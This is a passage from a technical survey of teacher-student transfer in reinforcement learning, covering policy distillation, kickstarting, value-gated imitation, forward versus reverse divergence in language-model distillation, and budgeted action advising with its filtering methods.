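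Their proof rests on a symmetry. If an update $g$ is the gradient of some function, then $\partial g_i/\partial\theta_j$ and $\partial g_j/\partial\theta_i$ are the same second derivative taken in a different order, so they must be equal. For distillation on the student's own paths $h$, the difference between them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(h)}{\partial \theta_j}\frac{\partial \ell(h)}{\partial \theta_i} - \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(h)}{\partial \theta_i}\frac{\partial \ell(h)}{\partial \theta_j}\right]$$

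which is generally not zero, because each weight affects both the disagreement and the path.

The student can converge to the teacher's policy even if the update is not the gradient of any loss. It does so when every state has its own parameters and every action keeps some probability, because how often the student visits a state changes only the size of the correction there, not its direction. Convergence can fail when states share parameters and the student also learns from reward.

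Czarnecki and colleagues construct a game with two decisions. The student first enters a left or a right room, then leaves by a left or a right exit. Let $p$ be its probability of choosing the right room and $q$ its probability of choosing the left exit. It can't tell the rooms apart, so $q$ is the same in both. The rewards are:

| | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −2 |
| Right room | 0 | −3 |

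The teacher can tell the rooms apart, and in the right room it prefers the right exit. The distillation loss is $-4(1-q)$ in that room and zero everywhere else.

The right room gives $2q - 1$ more reward than the left, so reward raises $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half. Reward also pushes $q$ up with strength $1 + 2p$. Distillation pushes $q$ down with strength $4p$, since it acts only when the student is in the right room. The net push on $q$ is therefore $1 - 2p$.

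Suppose the student starts with a high $q$. It learns to prefer the right room, and once $p$ passes one half, distillation outweighs reward and $q$ falls. When $q$ drops below one half, the right room is no longer worth choosing, so the student starts avoiding it. Distillation then has little effect, $q$ rises again, and the cycle repeats forever. Researchers often don't see this in practice because they shrink the learning rate or stop training early.

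The remedy is to include the missing part of the gradient. It has the same form as reinforcement learning with $-\ell$ as the reward, so it is enough to add an extra reward at each step:

$$\hat{r}_t = -\ell(s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

The correction penalizes the student for entering states where it will disagree with the teacher. In the two-room game, the push on $p$ becomes $2q - 1 + 4(1 - q) = 3 - 2q$, which is always positive. Training now settles, but the correction doesn't fix the teacher's errors. The student ends up choosing the right room and the right exit, which is the worst outcome, at −3.

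### Letting go of the teacher

A student that only imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of the states it visited. The reward of students that copied this teacher rose at first, then fell as they matched it more closely.

Kickstarting combines imitation with reward and gradually reduces the imitation. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the cross-entropy to an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

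$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T, \pi_\theta)$$

The student generates all the experience, and the weight $\lambda_k$ falls as the training iterations $k$ go by. They tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with scores capped at the human level of 100. A small teacher that scored 39.7 taught a larger student, with these results after 10 billion frames:

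| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 51.9 |
| Weight fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
| Weight falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Weight falls from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |
| Weight adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

With a fixed weight on matching the teacher, the student was well ahead of the one trained from scratch after 1 billion frames (40.0 against 31.1), but then it stayed near the teacher's level. By the end it was behind the student trained from scratch, a case of negative transfer. A weight that started high and fell slowly also did slightly worse than training without a teacher. The automatic method trains several students in parallel and periodically copies the network weights and settings of the better ones, so nobody has to guess the schedule.

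With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student reached a score of 73.8. To score 50, it needed 9.58 times fewer frames than a student trained from scratch, not counting the teachers' training. Knowledge also transferred between two laser-tag games. In the game with one opponent, rewards were so rare that even the specialist learned nothing. The specialist for the three-opponent game did learn, and the student that had both as teachers mastered both games. The weight on the single-opponent teacher soon fell to zero.

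In another task, the agent repeatedly searches the same maze from new starting points and scores well only if it remembers where the goal was. The kickstarted student learned to remember, although the teacher supplied only action probabilities. To predict the teacher's moves, the student had to recall what it had seen before its last restart. An inspector who read the target probabilities one state at a time would find no sign of memory.

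In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) require the student to work without the teacher by the end of training, since a project may replace its agent many times and can't keep every earlier one running. They call this weaning. It is harder here because the students learn Q-values. The teachers had trained for 400 million frames on each of ten Atari games, while the students trained for 10 million frames and stopped using the teacher after 6 million.

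Several existing methods did poorly in this test. Kickstarting, and a method that imitates stored moves, lost performance when the teacher's influence ended. The authors suspect that imitation had distorted the Q-values, so that they no longer agreed with the rewards. Their own method, QDagger, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}(\mathcal{D}) + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[H(\pi_T(\cdot|s), \pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\big]$$

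where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual error in predicting reward. The student first trains on the teacher's stored experience and then on its own, while $\lambda_t$ shrinks to zero. QDagger was the only method to overtake the teacher within 10 million frames, and it did so in 75% of runs. A student from scratch reached only 39% of the teacher's level in the same time.

The gains were less clear elsewhere. On a simulated running humanoid, the student led for the first 10 million steps, but an agent trained from scratch then caught up. In steering high-altitude balloons, one distilled student surpassed the teacher, but fine-tuning the teacher's weights worked even better. That teacher had trained over a wider region than the students' simulator covered, and its weights probably preserved some of what it had learned there. In Atari, two teachers with similar scores produced students of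 different quality, so a teacher's score does not fully predict how useful it will be.

Weaning the student off the teacher matters less when the teacher already performs the student's task well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator*, trained a four-legged robot to find a cube, pick it up and drop it in a basket. The simulated teacher received the exact positions of visible objects, while the student had only a camera and its own motor sensors. They kept the distillation weight fixed and mixed the teacher's episodes with the student's. The student succeeded in 78.3% of real-world trials. A student trained with distillation but no reward succeeded in 50.0%, with large differences between runs. A student trained with reward but no teacher never learned the task in simulation.

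### Using the teacher's value estimates

A shrinking weight treats all states alike, even though the student may surpass the teacher in one place long before another. If the teacher also has a critic, the student can compare value estimates and imitate only where the teacher's is higher:

$$\ell(s, \theta) = \begin{cases} H(\pi_T(\cdot|s), \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)) & \text{if } V_T(s) > V_\theta(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

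Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student that satisfies this loss everywhere is at least as good as its teacher, provided both value functions are exact. With the corrupted teachers, students that only copied levelled off at 2 to 4 points, and students that copied and also learned from reward levelled off at about 6.5. Students trained with this gate recovered the teacher's full performance of about 7.

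However, the values have to be correct for the target task. A critic trained in the world without doors overrates the squares in front of the locked door, so the gate would keep a struggling student imitating the teacher on those squares, where the teacher is stuck.

Reward shaping uses the critic more safely. The student ignores the teacher's action probabilities and receives a modified reward:

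$$\hat{r}_t = r_t + V_T(s_{t+1}) - V_T(s_t)$$

The student gets a bonus for moving to a state the teacher values more and a penalty for moving to one the teacher values less. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state (if discounting is ignored and the final state counts as zero). The student can't change this value, so the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for the real one.

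In the locked-door world, suppose the student starts 15 steps from the goal and fetches a key three steps further away. The teacher's value falls from 0.860 to 0.835 on the way to the key, so the student loses 0.025, which it regains on the way back. The bad critic discourages the detour but doesn't make it a net loss.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested an extreme case, a corridor with a reward of +1 at one end and −1 at the other. With an optimal teacher, students learned much faster by imitation than by shaping. When the teacher always walked to the −1 end and its value function matched that policy, every method that imitated the policy failed, while the shaped student still learned to walk to the +1 end.

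### Choosing what to accept from the teacher

*REPAINT* (Tao, Genc and colleagues, 2021) combines kickstarting with a filter on the teacher's experience. In alternate rounds of training, the teacher plays the target task and the algorithm scores its moves with the target task's reward. It estimates each move's advantage, or how much better the move turned out than the critic's estimate for that state. It discards every move whose advantage falls below a threshold $\zeta$ and trains the student's actor on the rest. The critic learns only from the student's own experience.

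The comparison below gives the number of training iterations needed to reach the best score of an agent trained from scratch:

| Target task and teacher | From scratch | Kickstarting | REPAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm; teacher learned to avoid the goal | 173 | 73 | 51 |
| Inner- and outer-lane racing; teacher learned the opposite lane (two tests) | 18 and 22 | never | 13 and 15 |
| StarCraft II; teacher learned only to build soldiers | 95 | 92 | 6 |

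In StarCraft II, the student had to build soldiers and then use them to hunt enemies on a larger map. With filtered experience but no kickstarting, it needed 24 iterations, so the filter accounts for most of the gain there. Scores in this game vary greatly between runs, so the exact factor is uncertain. Tao and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning in the racing tasks, and after two hours of training the car still showed its old lane habits.

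The filter can only select from the experience the teacher generates in the target task. It worked in StarCraft II because the teacher built useful soldiers from the start of the game. A teacher that never gets past a locked door would supply no experience of what lies beyond it, however lenient the filter's threshold.

CADENT makes the decision for each state and action by measuring how settled the student's own estimate is. Alinejad and colleagues designed it for students that keep a table of Q-values. At each step the student computes the error $\delta$ in its earlier estimate, much as a critic does. A running average $u$ tracks the size of these errors, and a gate $\omega$ turns it into a degree of trust:

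$$u \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,u + \eta\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(-k(u - c)\big)$$

$$\Delta Q = \omega\,\delta + (1-\omega)\big[r_{\text{stage}} + \lambda(\pi_T - \pi_\theta)\big]$$

$\eta$ sets how fast the average changes, $c$ is the gate's threshold and $k$ is its sharpness. The term $r_{\text{stage}}$ is a bonus for completing stages of the task, such as taking a key before opening a chest. The last term moves the student's action probabilities towards the teacher's. With $k = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, an average error of 0.9 gives the student's own experience a weight of 0.02, and an average error of 0.1 gives it 0.98.

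Alinejad and colleagues tested CADENT in four small environments, with five runs of each method. CADENT learned faster than ordinary distillation, stage bonuses alone and training from scratch. They write in one place that CADENT needed 40–60% fewer steps than the other methods, and in another that the other methods needed 40–60% more steps than CADENT, which would be a saving of only 29–38%. When they fixed the gate at 0.5 in one environment, the student still learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy.

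A steady estimate can still be wrong. The published procedure starts both the Q-values and the average error at zero. Where the student has never received a reward, its errors stay at zero, so the gate relies most on the student where it has learned nothing. The teacher's probabilities can still shift the estimates a little, but a task with very rare rewards would be a hard test of this rule. Alinejad and colleagues prove that each update stays within bounds but leave open whether training converges.

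### Forward and reverse divergence

The KL divergence changes when its two arguments trade places:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a \pi_T \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_T}$$

If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001, the action's forward term is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46. Its reverse term is $0.001 \times \ln 0.01$, or about −0.005. The sum over all actions is never negative, even when single terms are. If there is only one other action, the whole divergence is about 0.37 forward and 0.10 reverse.

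The more important difference is how hard each loss pushes the student to correct the omission. The push on the action's raw score, before the softmax, is $0.1 - 0.001 = 0.099$ for the forward loss and 0.0047 for the reverse loss, about 21 times weaker. As the student's probability approaches zero, the forward push stays near 0.1 and the reverse push disappears. The reverse loss pushes harder when the student takes an action the teacher would avoid, so it mainly penalizes those actions, while the forward loss mainly penalizes leaving out actions the teacher takes.

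Forward and reverse divergence both reach zero only when the two policies agree, so a student that can match the teacher perfectly has the same target under either one. A smaller student often can't match the teacher, and the two measures can then lead to different policies. Suppose a teacher steers left round a tree half the time and right the other half, and the student can represent only one steering angle with some spread around it. Minimising forward divergence tends to centre the student between the two angles, which steers it at the tree, while minimising reverse divergence tends to make it pick one side.

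### Skills and facts

A recent experiment with language models suggests that the direction of the divergence can determine what kind of knowledge is transferred. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). In on-policy distillation, a common method, the student writes an answer, and training uses reverse divergence to move each of its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

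Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial world in which they could control exactly what a model knew. The facts were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model can only memorise them. The skill was combining lookups, either in a chain, where each lookup uses the previous result, or in a tree, where the model works out separate branches and must keep one result while it computes another.

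The student began by learning 20 tables and how to follow chains, but no trees. One teacher was a copy of this student that went on to learn the other five tables. Another copy learned trees, using only the original 20 tables. An unchanged copy served as the control. Tang and Yang distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the student and repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights. The average accuracies were:

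| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Tree shapes absent from all training | 79.1% | 0.7% |
| New tables | One lookup in a new table | 13.1% | 0.03% |
| New tables | Chain of lookups in new tables | 0.5% | not given |

The student acquired almost all of the teacher's skill but very few of its facts. More attempts made little difference, and with 32 tries at each question the student still answered only 15.7% of the single lookups. When it got a chain wrong, it laid out every step correctly but filled in the wrong digits.

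To find the cause, Tang and Yang varied the divergence and the source of the text separately in two of the models. Changing from reverse to forward divergence raised accuracy on new facts from 11.0% to 54.1% in one model and from 33.0% to 94.1% in the other. Accuracy on the facts was almost the same whether the student or the teacher generated the text, but for trees, training on the student's own text made correct solutions more probable in every comparison.

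This follows from how the two divergences are calculated. A student that has never seen a table gives the right digit very little probability, so reverse divergence barely raises it. Reverse divergence does penalise the wrong digits, but the probability this frees tends to go to other digits the student already favours. For trees, the student already knew the lookups and had to change the order in which it used them, so it more often gave useful continuations appreciable probability from the start.

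Forward divergence did almost as well as reverse divergence on unseen trees, scoring 76.4% against 76.8% in the one model for which Tang and Yang report both figures. A mixture that sets the balance between the two separately for each token did better than either, with 64.3% on new facts and 86.4% on trees, although two other mixtures stayed below 14% on facts.

A test on real questions gave a similar but weaker pattern. A teacher that had learned 809 facts from 2026 answered 84.6% of questions about them, but after reverse distillation its student answered only 9.6%, slightly less than before. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of only 13 correct answers. The facts teacher's student gained four, although its distillation included no mathematics.

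Tang and Yang acknowledge that other studies reach different conclusions. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned facts on-policy from a version of itself that had the information in its prompt. Another group found that a teacher's probabilities can convey memorised facts that the student never saw in its training data, so they might also pass on unintended traits. Studies also disagree about whether distillation teaches new skills. The developers of the Qwen3 models report that distillation increased the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 64 tries, which suggests new ability. Others found that the original model can match its distilled version if it has enough tries, or that suppressing the student's own improbable tokens works as well without a teacher.

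These studies use different teachers and measure different things, so they don't refute the experiment with the tables, but they do show that the claim in its title doesn't hold in general. The result may also matter less for game-playing agents. An untrained student with seven possible actions gives each a probability of about one in seven, which is enough for reverse divergence to train on from the start. The problem would return if the student began with a confident policy that almost never chose the action it needed to learn.

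## Action advice: suggesting actions while the student learns

In action advice, an indicator $H(s)$ settles at every step of the student's training whether the teacher or the student chooses the next move:

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_T(\cdot|s_t) & \text{if } H(s_t) = 1 \\ \pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t) & \text{if } H(s_t) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The student learns from the result in either case. Its loss has no term that pulls its policy towards the teacher's, so in the long run it keeps an advised behaviour only if that behaviour earns reward.

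Human teachers had intervened in this way since the early 1990s, as Campbell and colleagues recount. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used a trained agent as the teacher and limited how often it could advise, and most later work builds on their version. They treat advice as a lucky form of exploration, since an untrained agent has to try random moves anyway and the teacher replaces some of them with better ones. The benefit depends on the student's initial Q-values. If these are too high, the student keeps trying new moves and is slow to repeat the advised ones, so Torrey and Taylor set them low.

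### What the two agents have to share

A suggestion names an action in the task, so the teacher and student need the same set of actions, but they can use different networks, learning algorithms and descriptions of the state. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, some agents described the maze with 7 carefully designed features and learned to score about 3,800 points. Others used 16 simpler features and reached about 2,600. The weaker agents could teach the stronger ones if they timed their advice well, and the students then outscored their teachers.

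The teacher must also be able to take the student's state as input. Campbell and colleagues assume that the source and target tasks have the same possible states and actions, although the agents may encounter them at very different rates. In the locked-door world, the teacher's input must therefore be able to represent keys and doors, even though the teacher never encountered any in training.

### Spending a budget

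Torrey and Taylor allowed the teacher a fixed number of suggestions, $n$. They hoped that agents would one day teach people, who have limited patience. Communication between agents may also be limited, and too much advice could hinder a student that differs greatly from its teacher. They proposed four rules for spending the budget, and Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, added the alternating rule:

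| Rule | The teacher advises, until the budget runs out, |
|---|---|
| Early | in every state the student meets |
| Alternating | once every $m$ steps |
| Importance | where the choice of action matters enough |
| Mistake correcting | where the choice matters and the student has announced a different action |
| Predictive | where the choice matters and the teacher predicts a different action |

The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions, according to the teacher's Q-values:

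$$I(s) = \max_a Q_T(s,a) - \min_a Q_T(s,a)$$

The gap is small in an empty corridor of the maze and large next to a ghost. The measure uses only the highest and lowest values, so actions worth 10, 10, 10 and 0 have the same importance as actions worth 10, 5, 5 and 0. Taylor and colleagues therefore also tried the variance (18.75 for the first set and 12.5 for the second) and the average distance from the mean (3.75 and 2.5), which gives extreme values less weight than the variance does.

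In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while each student trained for 1,000 games. Even this small amount of advice made a clear difference. When teacher and student used the same algorithm and features, mistake correcting worked better than importance advising, which was slightly but consistently better than early advising. With the 7-feature students, early advising was no better than no advice. With the 16-feature students, the teacher predicted 79% of moves correctly, and using these predictions worked as well as having the student announce its moves.

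The best schedule for giving advice depended on the student. The 16-feature students gained most from advice in their first 10 games, whereas the best mistake-correcting teacher for 7-feature students spread its advice across 100 games. Gains were smaller in Mountain Car, an easier task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

Early advice has an advantage that these comparisons may understate. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a student that follows its teacher for many consecutive steps is more likely to reach states that require a long series of correct moves. Its network also receives rewards sooner, which steadies its value estimates. In a gridworld test in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), early advising did reasonably well with a budget of 5,000 suggestions, but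 its greedy use of them made it a risky choice with a budget of 50,000.

### Who starts the exchange

Under Torrey and Taylor's rules, the teacher watches constantly and decides when to step in, which is tiring for a human teacher. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* proposed that the student and teacher start the exchange jointly, so that the teacher needs to watch less closely.

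The student can also ask for advice, for instance in states where its own policy is undecided. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a block-stacking task, and the student that asked earned higher and steadier rewards than one without advice. General rules given in advance were less successful. In a simple environment with no threats, the harmless-looking rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning much worse.

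The teacher can also learn when to advise, with the student's progress as its reward. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this in Pac-Man. They also found that how well an agent advises depends on both its average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average. Learning to teach takes a long time because the teacher has to watch many students train. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported that one such method took about 100 times as long to run as their own.

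In Castagna's method, several agents learn at once without a fixed teacher and share recorded experience instead of actions, choosing the most suitable source each time. This avoids a weakness of fixed teachers, whose suggestions can become outdated and keep an improving student from finding better actions.

### What bad advice costs

*Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Zhan and Taylor, 2015) proves that a finite amount of advice, good or bad, can't change the student's eventual performance if its learning algorithm converges. Q-learning with a table, for example, reaches the correct values if the student keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. After a thousand bad suggestions, the student still has infinitely many steps in which to correct its values.

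They checked this with 1,000 suggestions in two tasks. One was a corridor of 50 squares in which every step costs 1 point, and the other was Pac-Man. The "worst" teacher always suggested the action it considered worst:

| Teacher | Corridor, last episode | Corridor, all training | Pac-Man, last episode | Pac-Man, all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
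| Worst | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |

The final scores are almost the same, so the advice mainly changed how much reward the student collected during training. The theorem offers limited reassurance for transfer because it covers tables and simple linear functions, not deep networks, and doesn't specify how long recovery takes. If a teacher keeps a student at a locked door for most of a 500,000-step run, the student may not find the key before training stops. The theorem also doesn't cover unlimited advice. When Campbell and colleagues let the teacher choose every move, the student never learned a useful policy.

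### Advice that persists

In the original scheme, the student uses each suggestion once. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out that one try may not be enough to master an advised action in a noisy environment. Their student chooses between exploring, asking for advice and reusing old advice. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation*, the student trains a model to imitate the advice it has received and consults the model after the advice budget runs out. Guo and colleagues attach conditions to each suggestion, so the student can reuse it wherever those conditions hold.

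It is difficult to decide when two situations are similar enough to reuse advice. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, compared three kinds of memory. The simplest reuses advice only in exactly the same state. An older method sorts states into clusters and reuses advice within a cluster. Their own method uses an encoder, a network that turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers and is trained to predict the teacher's actions. The student stores each suggestion with its encoding. Later it finds the five most similar encodings above a similarity threshold and takes a majority vote of their actions, or an average if actions are continuous. It discards the result if the actions differ too much. The student reuses advice with a probability that starts at 80% and declines.

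They tested the memories on balancing a pole with two possible pushes (Cart-Pole), balancing one with a continuous force (Inverted Pendulum), and walking with a simulated four-legged robot (Ant). A further version of Ant hid the robot's forward and sideways speed. An adviser was available on half the steps. The average number of times each student reused advice was:

| Memory | Cart-Pole | Pendulum | Ant | Ant, speed hidden |
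|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (LSTM network) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder (Mamba network) | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Exact matching is of little use when states are continuous, because the same state almost never recurs. The high counts for clusters on Ant do not indicate quality, because the method sorted all the robot's possible postures into just two clusters.

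Over nine runs per method, the student learned faster early on with the encoder in all four tasks. On the pendulum, old advice hurt the student later in training. On Ant, a looser similarity threshold helped at first but eventually kept the student from settling on a policy. The memory doesn't check the quality of advice, so it also repeats mistakes. The method remained sensitive to an adviser that was wrong 10% of the time. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the gain may come from training the encoder on the teacher's actions rather than from better retrieval.

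Their experiments also show why a student has to be tested without its teacher. To prepare an adviser for the version with hidden speed, they trained a new agent with advice from an agent that could see everything. The new agent averaged about 2,500 points per episode while it received advice and about 1,400 when it played alone. Torrey and Taylor had avoided this problem by turning off advice whenever they tested a student.

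### Filtering advice from another task

Torrey and Taylor's rules assume that the teacher has mastered the student's task. In the locked-door world, importance advising relies on Q-values from a world without doors. Mistake correcting can do even more damage. If the student correctly turns towards the key while the teacher would head for the doorway, the rule would treat the student's move as a mistake and overrule it.

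Campbell and colleagues want the teacher to advise only where its action is worth more to the student than the student's own:

$$Q_{\pi_\theta}(s, a_T) > Q_{\pi_\theta}(s, a_\theta)$$

Nobody knows these values early in training, when advice is most useful. Their method, Introspective Action Advising, checks something easier to estimate: whether the teacher's policy earns about as much from this state in the target task as it did in the source task. It works as follows:

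1. Keep the teacher's critic, $V_{\text{src}}$, unchanged. Make a copy, $V_{\text{new}}$, and continue training the copy on the student's experience in the target task. The copy should reach accurate values sooner than a new network would.
2. Give no advice during a burn-in of $\delta$ steps, so that the copy has time to adjust.
3. After that, allow advice in a state only if $|V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{src}}(s)| \le \epsilon$.
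4. Where the test allows advice, give it with probability $\lambda^{t-\delta}$, which shrinks as training goes on.
5. Correct the updates of both the student and the copied critic for the mixture of actions in the data.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the teacher's critic values a square at 0.80. If the copy's value for that square has settled at 0.74, the difference is 0.06 and the teacher may advise. This could happen beyond the door, where the route to the goal hasn't changed. If the copy's value has fallen to 0.35, the difference is 0.45 and the student chooses for itself. This could happen on the near side, where the teacher's usual route now often ends at a locked door.

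The advice fades slowly at first. In the gridworld, $\lambda$ was 0.99999, so the probability of advice halved about every 69,000 steps and was below 1% by the end of the 500,000-step run. In the Atari games, the burn-in alone took 500,000 of the 10 million steps.

The correction in the last step is necessary because many algorithms, including the one Campbell and colleagues used, assume that the student chose its own actions. Suppose the teacher gives a move a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.2. Advice makes this move four times as common in the data as the student's policy would, so the student's update gives it a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The copied critic needs the inverse correction because it should estimate how well the teacher's policy does, but much of its data comes from the student. When the student chooses the same move, the critic's update gives it a weight of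 $0.8/0.2 = 4$. These importance ratios correct for one action at a time and don't fully correct for later moves in the episode, which also affect the reward.

Even with the correction, the test can therefore block useful advice. A clumsy student may fail to reach the goal from a square where the teacher would have succeeded. If the copied critic learns from that failure, its estimate falls too low for the advice to pass the test.

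### Where the value test goes wrong

Two similar values show that the teacher's policy does about equally well in both tasks, but it may do badly in both. Suppose the teacher never learned to reach the goal from one corner of the source task, so its critic values that corner at 0.02. In the target task, the copy values it at 0.01. The difference is far below 0.1, so the teacher's advice passes the test even though its policy fails to reach the goal from that corner in either task.

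To close this gap, Campbell and colleagues assume that any teacher better than random is better than the student, since the student acts almost at random early in training. They fade out the advice to approximate the unknown point at which this stops being true.

The teacher's advice has to be better than random in each state where it is given, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that. If the teacher keeps walking into the same wall in a corner, its advice there is worse than random, because a student moving at random might get out.

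Even when the assumption holds, the advice may be poor. Taylor and colleagues describe a duel in the game StarCraft in which the agent loses 0.3 points at every step. An agent that never engages the enemy loses 300 points over a full episode, and one that wins from behind cover gains about 20. Some agents learned to walk straight at the enemy and die quickly, for a total of about −15. If such an agent taught a student on a slightly different map, its values would be close to −15 in both tasks, so its advice would satisfy the assumption. The agent would also outscore a beginner that wanders until time runs out. The student would get a chance to discover that it could win only as the advice faded.

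The fading also shares the limitation of kickstarting's shrinking weight, since it follows one schedule for every state.

The copied critic starts out identical to the original, so without a burn-in every state passes the test at first, including those in front of the locked door. Campbell and colleagues used no burn-in in the gridworld. The test also doesn't distinguish a rise in a state's value from a fall. If a state's value rises from 0.35 to 0.80 because the target task has a shortcut that the teacher's policy happens to use, the test blocks the teacher's advice even though that advice has become more useful.

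The threshold matters most. Campbell and colleagues list 0.9 as their default for the gridworld, though the episode they illustrate uses 0.1. If the goal is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a loss of more than 0.9 is possible only within about ten steps of the goal, so a threshold of 0.9 blocks very little advice. Their map of the advice fits this, since the teacher often advised in the rooms before the door at 0.9 but only in the rooms near the goal at lower thresholds. They say the right threshold seems to depend on the source task, and they leave choosing it automatically to later work.

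Rewards also have to be on a similar scale in both tasks. If the target task gave ten times the reward for the same achievement, almost every value would change by more than $\epsilon$. In Atari, Campbell and colleagues avoided this by reducing every reward to −1, 0 or 1. They expect very different tasks to make the value estimates unstable, and they predict that this will usually lead to too little advice rather than bad advice. The Ms. Pac-Man results are a reason not to rely on that prediction. Ms. Pac-Man was the only game in which the method ended up doing harm, and the amount of advice varied widely between runs. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the teacher failed to tell good advice from bad.

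### Testing whether the teacher knows the state

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change in estimated value can come from a change in the task or from a poor estimate. It proposes instead that the teacher advise only in states that resemble those it trained on, which can be tested without a critic.

They measure familiarity from the raw scores $f_a(s)$ that the teacher's network gives each action before the softmax. In its simplest form, the energy score is

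$$\phi(s) = \log \sum_a e^{f_a(s)}$$

The action probabilities would be a worse guide, because the softmax discards the scores' overall size. Raw scores of 10, 8 and 8 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 1 (0.79, 0.11 and 0.11), but their energy scores are 10.24 and 3.24. Deng and colleagues show that as an actor-critic teacher nears its final policy, training tends to raise the energy score of the states the teacher visits. They strengthen this effect with an extra loss that raises scores in the teacher's own states and lowers them in unfamiliar ones. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the scores from the teacher's training, usually the median. The advice is gradually reduced to zero by the middle of the student's training.

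In the paper's own version of the locked-door world, states after the student had taken the key scored higher than states before it, although the teacher had never seen a door in either situation. Counting visits could not have distinguished the two. In a simpler test, where the goal could appear in a familiar room or a new one, filtered advice improved students' performance by 46% over training from scratch, compared with 6% for unfiltered advice.

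This test assumes that the teacher is nearly optimal in the states it knows and that any change in the task is visible. When Deng and colleagues used a teacher at 15% of full proficiency, filtered and unfiltered advice gave almost the same gain, about 13%, while kickstarting gave 23%. A teacher can know a state well and still have learned to act badly in it. If the lock on a door were invisible, the near side would look entirely familiar and the teacher would advise the student to walk into the door. The value test would eventually detect that the expected reward never came. CADENT's gate uses a different signal, the size of the student's own errors.

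The familiarity test also works less well when nearly everything in the task has changed. In a cooking game based on Overcooked, Deng and colleagues changed both the recipes and the available ingredients. Almost no state passed the test when the threshold was set at the median, so the teacher gave practically no advice until the researchers lowered the threshold to the 20th percentile.

### Advice for language-model agents

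Researchers have recently applied the same questions to agents built on language models, where each call to a strong teacher costs money. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to complete tasks in a web browser, with the older OpenAI model GPT-4o as its teacher. This is a looser kind of advice, because the teacher may demonstrate the whole task after the student has failed but doesn't step in during an attempt. The student then trains on the comparison between its failed attempt and the demonstration before its next task.

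Their rule for calling the teacher asks whether the teacher is likely to succeed. The system records how each earlier demonstration turned out, finds the most similar past tasks and computes a weighted success rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher produced a usable demonstration of task $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, the threshold for calling the teacher was 0.35. Suppose three past tasks have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the teacher succeeded only on the most similar one, $\hat{p}$ is 0.45 and the system calls the teacher. If it succeeded only on the least similar one, $\hat{p}$ is 0.25 and the system skips the call to save money. When there is too little evidence, the system calls the teacher anyway.

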